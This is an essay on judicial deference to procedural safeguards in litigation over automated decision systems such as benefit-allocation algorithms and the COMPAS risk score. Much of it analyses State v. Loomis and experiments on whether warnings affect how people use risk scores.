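# Judicial deference to procedural safeguards in cases about automated decision systems

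## Automated decisions, safeguards and the questions a court can ask

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, match or flag that an official or company relies on. Governments have used such systems for decades. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) described software that ended people's Medicaid and food stamps, picked out parents for child-support claims and kept travellers off planes. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) described others that rated schoolteachers in Texas, cut off unemployment benefits in Michigan and estimated the risk posed by criminal defendants in Wisconsin.

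People who lose a benefit, a job or their liberty because of an automated decision sometimes sue. The defendant usually points to procedural safeguards, which are steps or rules meant to prevent or correct wrong decisions. Courts have responded differently. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using a risk score at sentencing if it came with written warnings. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal faulted a police force for not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system whose workings outsiders could not check. Much depends on whether judges accept a safeguard because a document provides for it or want evidence that it works.

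The usual safeguards are these:

- Notice: the affected person learns that software played a part in the decision, and why the decision went against them.
- Human review: an official looks at the output before anyone acts on it, and may depart from it.
- Warnings: whoever receives a score also receives a written caution about its limits.
- Written policies: rules restrict who may use the system, on whom and for what purpose.
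- Impact assessments: before launch, the organisation writes down the risks to people and its plans for reducing them.
- Audits and validation studies: someone measures how well the outputs match real outcomes among the people the system covers.
- Records: staff keep the data and the software version behind each decision, so that a reviewer can reproduce it.
- Appeals: the affected person can have the case decided again, preferably by somebody else.

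Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) drew up recommendations for American agencies in *Challenging the Machine*, after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. They thought no single feature could secure a person's ability to challenge a decision. They wanted agencies to test the challenge process on real examples before launch, and they warned that even a robust process is not enough if people cannot find or use it. These recommendations are advice on good administration, whereas a judge has to apply a legal test.

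### The legal tests

The main U.S. test for government procedures comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled, so his payments stopped. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then gone to a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that his constitutional right to due process entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court had required such a hearing for welfare recipients six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

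Six of the eight justices who took part ruled against him. Justice Powell, for the majority, told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly take that interest away, together with "the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards";
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that extra procedure would take.

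Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so a worker who wrongly loses them will usually suffer less. He thought the risk of error was modest because the decision rests mainly on doctors' written reports, to which an oral hearing would add little. Hearings on demand would also cost a good deal. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the idea that the hardship would be limited speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

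*Mathews* expressly requires the judge to consider the value of a safeguard. But that value need only be "probable", so the judge can estimate it, and Powell wrote that the rules should follow the risk of error in the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions. A court can therefore apply the test faithfully without any measurement of what a safeguard achieves.

Citron argued that the *Mathews* balancing test suits software badly. Finding out why a program reached its result takes expert work at a high, fixed cost, while correcting a fault benefits everyone the program misjudged. In a hypothetical case where an expert's examination costs $60,000 and the claimant stands to lose $4,000 a year, the examination looks like a waste of money. If the same fault has affected 500 people, $2 million a year is at stake and the examination is worth paying for. Nothing in *Mathews* prevents a judge from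 counting the benefit to everyone affected, since Powell added up the cost of hearings across all recipients, but a judge with a single claimant in court may well not do so.

In Europe, the starting point is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law" and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime. According to the *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), compiled by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, judges first establish that the complaint concerns a protected interest and that an authority interfered with it. They then examine the quality of law, meaning whether the rules that allow the interference are accessible and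 foreseeable and protect people against arbitrary use. In *Lia v. Malta* (2022), an authority refused a couple fertility treatment because of the woman's age. The rules called an age between 25 and 42 "desirable", but the authority treated 42 as a fixed limit, and the Court found that the refusal was not in accordance with the law.

If a measure fails at that stage, the Court can find a violation without asking whether it was necessary and proportionate. Proportionality requires an interference to be suitable, necessary and fairly balanced against its aim. Safeguards count at both stages. Domestic law must contain adequate safeguards for the interference to be lawful, and they are also, in the guide's words, "especially material" when the Court decides whether a state has stayed within its margin of appreciation, the latitude it is allowed. A government that writes good safeguards into its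 legislation therefore improves its position at both stages, possibly before anyone has looked at how officials apply them.

Indian constitutional law relies on proportionality too. In 2017 a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court of India held in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Justice Chandrachud, writing for four of the judges, required any intrusion to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Justice Kaul added a requirement of procedural guarantees against abuse. The Court had set out a four-step test for proportionality the year before, in *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh*. The measure must serve a proper purpose and be rationally connected to it, there must be no less restrictive measure available that would achieve the purpose equally well, and the measure's benefits must be in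 fair proportion to the harm to the right.

For an automated system, each of these steps depends on facts that can be checked. A rational connection to preventing fraud depends on the software actually finding fraud. The final balance depends on how many people the software wrongly refuses and how many of those refusals a safeguard corrects. Whether a court checks these facts depends on how deferential it is.

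### Deference on facts, predictions and policy

Deference is a court's choice to accept another body's judgment on a question instead of deciding the question on the evidence. It varies with the kind of question.

In American disability law, for example, each level of administrative appeal considers the case afresh, but a federal judge reviewing the final decision must treat the agency's findings of fact as conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. The judge may therefore have to uphold a finding that a claimant can work despite suspecting otherwise.

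Courts also defer to predictions, since nobody can yet prove them true or false. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court gave federal agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of the environmental studies they must write before approving projects, as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explained. The law firm Fredrikson noted that this deference covers an agency's "predictive and scientific judgments", and contrasted it with *Loper Bright* (2024), under which courts do not defer to agencies on what a statute means.

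The UK Supreme Court took a similar line in 2025 in *Shvidler*, a case on sanctions against people whom the government linked to Russia. It held that judges must assess proportionality for themselves but give the executive a wide margin (Zybutz, *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*, 2025). The law firm Orrick stressed in *UK Supreme Court Considers the Conflict Between Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025) that this margin extends to the link between the sanctions and their political objective. Assessing that link largely means forecasting the effect of the pressure.

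Policy judgments are choices between aims, such as how many wrongful refusals a government will tolerate in order to pay everyone else quickly. A court may have no better claim than a minister to make these choices, and perhaps a worse one. Lewis Graham and Marion Sandner wrote on the blog Strasbourg Observers in May 2026 that, on social and economic matters, the European Court usually asks only whether a measure is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

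A claim about a safeguard can be a matter of fact, prediction or policy. Whether an agency posted its notices on time is a fact. Whether caseworkers will overrule a wrong score in a system that starts next month is a prediction. How long a person should have to wait for an appeal is largely policy. A prediction can also become a question of fact. Once the system has run for a year, the agency has files that would show whether caseworkers overrule wrong scores. If it still asks for the deference due to a prediction, it is asking the court not to examine those files.

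In *Mathews*, the majority gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgment that their own procedures were fair. That judgment mixed fact with policy and concerned a programme about twenty years old, with plenty of results to examine.

### Existence, adequacy, operation, effect

Four things can be shown about a safeguard: its existence, its adequacy (it would suffice if people followed it), its operation (people do follow it) and its effect (it reduces error or harm). The appeal route in Eldridge's case shows that a safeguard can have some of these without the others.

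A copy of the regulations was enough to prove that the safeguards existed. A worker who lost disability benefits could ask the state agency to reconsider, then have a hearing before an administrative law judge (an agency official who decides cases), then ask an appeals council for further review, and finally go to court. But regulations could provide just as many stages and still be worthless, for instance if every appeal went back to the official who had made the decision and nobody gave reasons.

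Judging whether safeguards are adequate means judging their design. Reconsideration was usually decided by different people from those who made the first decision. The worker could submit new evidence and bring a lawyer or a friend, who was entitled to read the whole file. Anyone who won received back pay. Powell reviewed features like these and found them sufficient, though the design's weakest point was that payments stopped during the appeal. A judge can make this kind of assessment entirely from documents, assuming that officials and claimants behave as the documents provide.

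To show that a safeguard operates in practice, someone has to look at files, waiting times and staff. In *Mathews*, the government conceded that claimants waited 10 to 11 months between requesting a hearing and receiving a decision, and more than a year counting from the day their benefits stopped.

Arkansas is a worse example. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' assessments, to determine how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, and many people's hours fell sharply. They could appeal, and due process required the state to maintain their existing hours until the appeal ended, a protection Eldridge did not have. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) records their lawyer Kevin De Liban's account that the state failed to do this even for people who had appealed properly. Meanwhile, the agency cited the appeals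 process as a reason it needed no reform. De Liban was suing over those failures and is not neutral, but the agency was clearly treating the existence of an appeals process as proof that it worked.

Effect is the hardest to establish, and *Mathews* contains an early dispute over how to measure it. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed, while the government preferred a figure of 3.3% for the same system. Appeals at one stage or another overturned 12.2% of all benefit denials, and about three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took two months. Excluding the reversals at reconsideration gives the 3.3% figure. Powell called the figures relevant but "certainly not controlling", partly because claimants could add evidence as they went along and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination.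 A reversal therefore did not prove that the earlier decision had been wrong on the evidence then in the file.

He was right to distrust the numbers, but there is a larger gap in them. They count only people who appealed and won. The effect of an appeal route on wrongful refusals is

share of wrongful refusals corrected = (share of wrongly refused people who appeal) × (share of those who win).

Suppose two agencies each wrongly refuse 1,000 people. At the first, 100 appeal and 60 win, so the success rate is 60% and appeals correct 6% of the errors. At the second, 800 appeal and 480 win, so the success rate is also 60%, but appeals correct 48% of the errors. Reversal rates alone would not reveal this difference. To measure it, someone would have to carefully re-decide a random sample of refusals, including those nobody contested.

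There are reasons to expect the share who appeal to be low. Citron found that poor notice discourages people from seeking hearings. At the workshop that Richardson and colleagues summarised, Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program said that a wrong decision can itself put people off appealing, and their benefits then stay low. Citron also described a tendency among hearing officers to presume that the computer is right. A hearing can therefore take place on time and follow the required procedure but still leave a wrong decision in place.

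A finding that a safeguard exists does not establish that it is well designed, used or effective. An appeal route can exist but be badly designed, be well designed but go unused, or run exactly as designed before officials who always confirm the software's answer. Inferring in the other direction, from results back to design, is much more reliable. If a careful study shows that appeals correct most wrongful refusals, there is little need to argue about whether the regulations are in order.

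Courts are familiar with the gap between a rule and its application. In *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must enact criminal laws that effectively punish rape and must also apply them in practice through investigation and prosecution. Judges can still reasonably limit their review to whether safeguards are adequate as designed when a system has not started, because it has no operating record. Requiring proof that the safeguards work before launch would block every new programme, including those that would treat people better than the officials they replace. This reason for limited review weakens the longer the system runs.

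### The tool and the safeguard

Evidence about the software's accuracy is weak evidence about whether the safeguard around it works, and vice versa. Even a highly accurate tool produces some wrong refusals, and a useless appeal route leaves them all uncorrected. But an inaccurate tool may do little damage if reviewers have the time and authority to overrule it.

In lawsuits, an answer about safeguards often stands in for an answer about accuracy. Defence lawyers in Washington, DC, challenged SAVRY, a questionnaire-based tool for estimating the risk that a young person will be violent, after their client was labelled high risk and lost the probation he had expected in return for a guilty plea. They objected that they could find only two validation studies of the tool, one an unpublished master's thesis and the other more than twenty years old. The judge refused to allow the assessment. Other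 judges have since admitted SAVRY over the same objection, on the ground that they can see the underlying information and will give the score "appropriate weight". That reply relies on a safeguard, the judge's own scrutiny, and doesn't address whether the tool is accurate. Nobody seems to have offered evidence that judges do scrutinise the scores in this way, or that their scrutiny has any effect.

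The distinction matters because a given safeguard catches only certain errors. Landau and colleagues listed several ways an automated decision can go wrong. Developers may train the system on bad data, the code may misstate the law, a person's record may contain a mistake, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also get some cases wrong even when everyone does their job perfectly.

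An individual appeal works very well for correcting a mistaken record, since the claimant knows the facts, but badly for correcting a faulty formula. In Oregon, disability lawyers discovered that the state had written a 30% across-the-board cut in care hours into its assessment tool. An official who checked one person's details and ran the tool again would have got the same reduced figure and seen nothing wrong. Finding such an error takes an audit, or a lawsuit that forces the state to reveal the formula.

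The better court orders treat the tool itself separately from the procedures for challenging its decisions. In the Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, over a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, the judge ordered the state to test the formula regularly and, separately, to make sure people had help with their appeals. Edwards observed that judges in some other American cases seemed unwilling to examine the tool at all and dealt only with the notices people had received.

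### Judicial review, civil trials and the burden of proof

The kind of proceeding also affects how much a court can learn about a safeguard. In judicial review, a person or organisation challenges the lawfulness of a public body's decision or conduct. In an ordinary civil trial, the court decides what happened and whether the defendant is liable. The parties disclose documents to each other, and lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses in person.

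Judicial review in England and Wales leaves most of that out. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide* (2025 edition), parties give evidence in writing, and judges allow oral evidence only exceptionally. The general rules on disclosure do not apply. Where the parties dispute a fact, the judge will usually conclude that resolving it was the decision-maker's job, because the court's role is to supervise officials, not to make their decisions for them.

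A duty of candour partly makes up for this. Both sides must put all relevant information before the court, including material that damages their own case, and the law firm Pinsent Masons considers that this often requires more than ordinary disclosure would. But the public body carries out its duty itself, and if it has never counted how often its reviewers overrule the software, it has no figure to disclose.

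If a senior official states in writing that trained staff review every flag the system raises, and nobody cross-examines the official, the judge will generally accept the statement unless undisputed evidence makes it plainly wrong. English courts can, however, reject a witness statement that conflicts with documents from the time. In *Gardner* (2022), a case against the health secretary, the court added that the absence of such documents may also count against a defendant, particularly one whose evidence is in general terms. A claimant could use that against an agency that describes careful human review but has no log of it.

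Live questioning can bring out much more than written evidence. Calo and Citron recount that when the Arkansas care algorithm reached a federal court, agency officials admitted they did not know how it worked. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants had found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect them. Written statements from the same people might have described a validated instrument with a right of appeal. American courts also conduct some reviews on paper. A judge hearing a disability claimant's challenge to an individual refusal works from the transcript of the agency's record.

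When the evidence leaves a question open, the party with the burden of proof loses on that question. The English guide expressly applies this rule to judicial review, so if the judge cannot resolve a conflict in the written evidence, the fact is treated as unproved, which counts against the party that had to prove it.

The burden of proof can decide a case about safeguards, because often nobody has measured whether they work. A benefits agency might have an appeal route but no data on how many wrongful refusals it corrects. Under Article 8, once a claimant has shown an interference with private life, the government must justify it, so a court that considered the safeguard's actual effect would hold the missing data against the government. In a due process claim in the United States, the claimant must persuade the judge that the existing procedures fall short, and officials' good-faith view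 of those procedures carries substantial weight, so the missing data hurts the claimant. The agency has the files needed to measure how many wrongful refusals appeals correct, but the American rule gives it little reason to examine them.

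## Warnings to the decision maker: State v. Loomis

The lack of evidence also counted against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin had not completed any study of how well its sentencing risk score predicted crime among its own offenders. The state's Supreme Court required that judges be warned of this in writing, among other things, but it upheld Loomis's sentence even though his judge had not received those warnings.

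### The shooting, the score and the sentence

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in which they believed he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

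A corrections officer then prepared a presentence investigation report, the background file that a judge reads before sentencing, and attached a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is risk assessment software from Northpointe, now called Equivant. It compares information from a person's criminal file and an interview with data on a larger group, then scores the person from one to ten on each of three risks, which are reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

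The report included a caution from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether a person goes to prison, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them in "determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the results of the risk assessment. Ruling out probation meant sending Loomis to prison, so the score contributed to a decision the department had said it was not meant for. Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision after release. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

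Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a judge who sees a COMPAS chart does not know how the program compares the defendant with its reference population, or even whether that population comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused. He said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals then asked the state's Supreme Court to decide whether using COMPAS at sentencing violates due process.

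### Checking the answers without seeing the formula

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), and all seven justices agreed with the result. Loomis made three due process arguments. The first was that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS because Northpointe treats its weighting of each factor as a trade secret.

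He relied on two cases about undisclosed files. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court found a denial of due process because a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the lawyers had not seen in full. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals extended the principle to non-capital sentences, because the defendant is best placed to correct mistakes in the report.

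Bradley thought the comparison imperfect, since Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. Loomis could check each of the 21 questions and answers it listed, including the number of times he had been arrested (12), charged while on probation (4) and returned to custody while on parole (5 or more). According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of information such as substance abuse and criminal associates. Loomis could also use other information to argue that the scores were wrong.

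Like the official's re-check in Oregon, this can catch an error in the record but not in the formula. The program uses weights to turn 21 answers into a score, and Loomis could not tell whether it gave 12 arrests too much weight. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed this problem.

### Studies the court would not weigh

Bradley accepted that Loomis had a right to accurate information whether or not *Gardner* and *Skaff* applied, so she turned to the research on COMPAS. It conflicted:

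- A New York study from 2012 found that the general reoffending scale had "satisfactory predictive accuracy".
- Researchers who reviewed the evidence for California's prison system in 2007 found nothing sound to show that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. They could not recommend using it on individuals.
- California's own validation study in 2010 called COMPAS reliable. The general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, and the violence scale did not. On this measure 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.
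- The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

Wisconsin had no completed study of its own. Bradley did not decide which of these researchers were right. In footnote 29 she wrote that the justices were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of the data, and that nobody should read the opinion as endorsing any of it.

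In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, for instance by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. The side offering the evidence has to show that it passes. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail. Bradley answered in footnote 27 that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the court did not need to consider the argument. Under *Daubert*, the State would have had to show that COMPAS was reliable despite the lack of a Wisconsin study, but at sentencing the court required only that a warning mention the lack of one.

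### Group data and gender

Loomis's second argument was that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that COMPAS describes groups. Northpointe's guide and the Department of Corrections both described the tool that way. According to the department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even without having committed a violent offence.

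Bradley conceded that a sentence decided by the score would raise a due process problem, but she answered that judges can disagree with the score. The corrections department expected its staff to depart from the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and she expected judges to exercise similar discretion. She cited no count of how often staff or judges had actually departed from it.

The third argument concerned gender. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, the two sides disagreed about how the program uses it. Loomis said the program treats being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compares each person with others of the same gender. Bradley held that either way the use of gender "promotes accuracy", since men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. She was making a reasonable guess about well-built tools rather than a finding about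 COMPAS. She added that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender, which Wisconsin law required him to prove by clear and convincing evidence. He had to prove this even though neither he nor Horne had seen the formula. He had not brought an equal protection claim, the usual way to attack a rule that treats men and women differently.

### The written advisement

Bradley rejected all three arguments but attached conditions to the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

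Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now set out these limits in a written advisement, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
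- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that the developer had given the last of these cautions himself in an interview with ProPublica. Bradley wanted the cautions to change with the research, so that a completed Wisconsin study would remove or replace the caution about validation.

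The limits are hard to apply. Bradley allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision. A judge who decides that a person can't will normally send that person to prison. The score may therefore influence the finding that leads to prison, as long as it does not determine that finding alone. Chief Justice Roggensack, concurring, tried to clarify the limit by saying that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell the two apart from a transcript, and a careful judge can comply by saying "considered" instead of "relied on".

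In Loomis's own case, the justices accepted that Horne had been unaware of the five cautions but held that this did not matter, because he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had not helped by conceding at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if COMPAS had not been used. But the main evidence of the score's weight was Horne's own later account of his reasoning, given in response to a motion attacking it. Horne may have been entirely sincere, but *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a small study of how eight judges responded to explanations of a pretrial risk score, draws on earlier experiments in which people tended to underestimate how much algorithmic advice had influenced them.

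The requirement of independent reasons has another weakness. The justices did check the record for compliance with this requirement, and found that Horne had discussed the gravity of the offence, Loomis's character and the protection of the public. But Horne also said that the high scores had "reinforced" what he saw in Loomis's history. Because the scores themselves depend largely on criminal history, they gave his view of that history little independent support.

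For none of the safeguards did the court have evidence of effect:

| Safeguard | Evidence before the court | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's chance to check the 21 answers | The COMPAS report in his file | Existence, and adequacy against mistaken records only |
| Department's caution on using scores | Its text, and a transcript in which prosecutor and judge used the scores anyway | Existence |
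| Judge's freedom to disagree with the score | Sentencing law, and a forecast about corrections staff | Existence |
| Independent reasons | The sentencing transcript | Operation, in one case |
| Written advisement | None, since the court was creating it | Adequacy, as a prediction |

### What the justices knew about COMPAS

Bradley predicted that the advisement would let judges "better assess the accuracy of the assessment" and give it the right weight. Justice Abrahamson joined the majority, but her concurrence makes this hard to believe. She wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without comment, over the dissent of Abrahamson, who thought the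 court "needed all the help it could get". Bradley then cited Northpointe's publications in the opinion.

Justice Abrahamson, concurring, would have required sentencing judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She also cited research that the majority had left out, including a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Her proposal would at least give an appeal court something to review, but it would also require busy trial judges to make an evaluation that the seven justices, with full briefing, had said they were in no position to make.

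A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the advisement would fail. Judges would learn that critics had raised questions, but not how serious the questions were, so they could not know how much to discount a score. They could not work it out themselves, because the method was secret and few studies existed. They would also still face pressure to use the tools from legislatures, professional bodies and their own habits of mind. One such habit is anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls later judgments towards it even if the number is poor evidence.

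### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the advisement in an experiment, reported in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the main version, participants first decided about bail on their own and then saw a machine prediction. Some received the warnings from *Loomis*.

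The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was, and how confident they felt. They did not change whether participants would grant bail, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, and participants got no better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend. The researchers then tried to make the warnings work:

- They rewrote them in plain language and told participants directly that the predictions were not very accurate. The results were essentially the same.
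- They dropped the first decision, so that participants saw the prediction from the start. The warnings still did not affect bail.
- They included more cases of violent crime, and this changed nothing.
- They gave feedback and paid participants for correct answers, which had a small and only weakly significant effect.
- They added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment. Participants now followed the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

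The last result is the most damaging to the court's theory. A warning can lower trust in a tool overall, but that helps only if people lose more trust in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi put COMPAS's accuracy at slightly over 65% in an earlier experiment, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. Suppose the score is right about 65 defendants in 100, and a newly cautious judge ignores it in 20 cases chosen at random. The judge discards about 13 right predictions and 7 wrong ones, and gains only by getting more than 13 of those 20 cases right unaided. None of the five cautions helps a judge tell which predictions are wrong.

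The participants were jurors rather than judges, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone went to jail. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) raises this concern about crowdsourced studies in general but argues that they can still reveal general patterns in how people use such tools. Sentencing also differs from bail decisions. A Wisconsin judge who sees the advisement every week might learn something from it that a one-time participant would not, or might stop reading it. The state's records could help settle the matter, since they cover sentences from before and after July 2016.

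Warnings sometimes work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments with a medical task that people adopted less of an AI's bias when warned about AI bias and error. Judges using COMPAS get less information, since the caution about race mentions only "questions" that "some studies" have raised and gives no rate or direction of error that a judge could correct for.

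Judges may also follow a score for a reason that warnings about its accuracy would not address. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. A judge with that motive may follow a tool while knowing it is unreliable. The effect may be weaker with COMPAS, which gives a score rather than an explicit recommendation.

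### Malenchik and later cases

To support the value of risk scores, Bradley relied on *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, in which Justice Dickson (2010) of the Indiana Supreme Court considered two questionnaires, the LSI-R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, and the SASSI, which screens for substance abuse. The State told the court that people in the field widely recognised the LSI-R as valid and reliable. Dickson held that such scores could supplement the judge's view of the other evidence, but could not count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or determine the length of a sentence. Two years earlier, in *Rhodes v. State*, the Indiana Court of Appeals had objected that a standardised score undercuts the judge's duty to craft an individual sentence.

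Dickson left the weight of the scores to trial courts, writing, "We defer to the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" (quoted in The Indiana Lawyer, *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*). In the companion case, *J.S. v. State*, the trial judge had disregarded the defendant's LSI-R score, and the justices found no error in that either (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010). Under the two rulings, an Indiana judge may use a score or ignore it, which leaves little for an appeal to correct. Six years later, Bradley quoted *Malenchik* to say that these tools help judges evaluate offenders, but that court had left it to trial judges to decide how much they help.

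Wisconsin's warnings were still an advance on Indiana's approach. Indiana courts continue to apply *Malenchik* and *J.S.*, and the legal database vLex lists *O'Connor v. State*, a non-binding decision from April 2023, among the appeals that cite them. Other courts have been stricter about disclosure to the defendant. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was denied due process because he could not see the full LSI-R assessment behind the conditions of his probation. That ruling is consistent with *Loomis*, in which the court relied heavily on the 21 answers the defendant could see.

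Readers have drawn very different lessons from *Loomis*. Northpointe's successor company announced the decision under the headline *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing, and quoted the court's statement about proper use. The case has become a standard example in academic writing. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) uses it to study how American judges might treat measures of algorithmic fairness, and singles out the court's approval of gender as a factor. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that by calling for judicial discretion, the court eased its own worries about risk scores without reducing the harm they do.

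### Judges and imperfect information

The best defence of the court is that judges weigh imperfect information every day. A sentencing judge hears a probation officer's impressions, a mother's plea and a possibly insincere apology, none of which anyone has validated. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing partly so that judges can hear such information. Excluding COMPAS would not stop judges from predicting crime either. Bradley pointed out that many decisions in criminal justice have rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice, and a mediocre score could still be better than a hunch. A score can also keep a low-risk person out of prison.

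Some evidence suggests that judges do not simply follow scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported preliminary results from a randomised trial in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a pretrial risk score in only some cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which is consistent with Horne's account of how he sentenced Loomis.

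Even so, the defence works better for a mother's plea than for COMPAS, because judges know how mothers talk about their sons and can ask them questions. Judges have no comparable experience of how a secret formula goes wrong, and may never find out whether a person they imprisoned as high risk would have reoffended. The Dane County result also weakens the case for using scores at all. If a score barely affects decisions, a state loses little by keeping it out of sentencing until someone has checked it locally, and if it does affect them, its accuracy matters a great deal.

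The trial also bears on Loomis's gender argument. It found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences. These were early data on a different tool. But a pattern like this is visible only across many cases, and Loomis had to prove the influence of gender from the record of his own case.

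Judges' everyday skill with doubtful evidence supports admitting the score more than it supports the five cautions, because it does not show that the cautions improve that skill. The court also had other options. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *State v. Loomis* suggested excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies existed. Bradley wrote that jurisdictions using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, yet she set no deadline for a Wisconsin study and no consequence for going without one. The Department of Corrections had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, so by the time of the ruling it had about four years of scores it could have compared with what people went on to do.

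## Low error rates and promised remedies: the Aadhaar judgment in Puttaswamy

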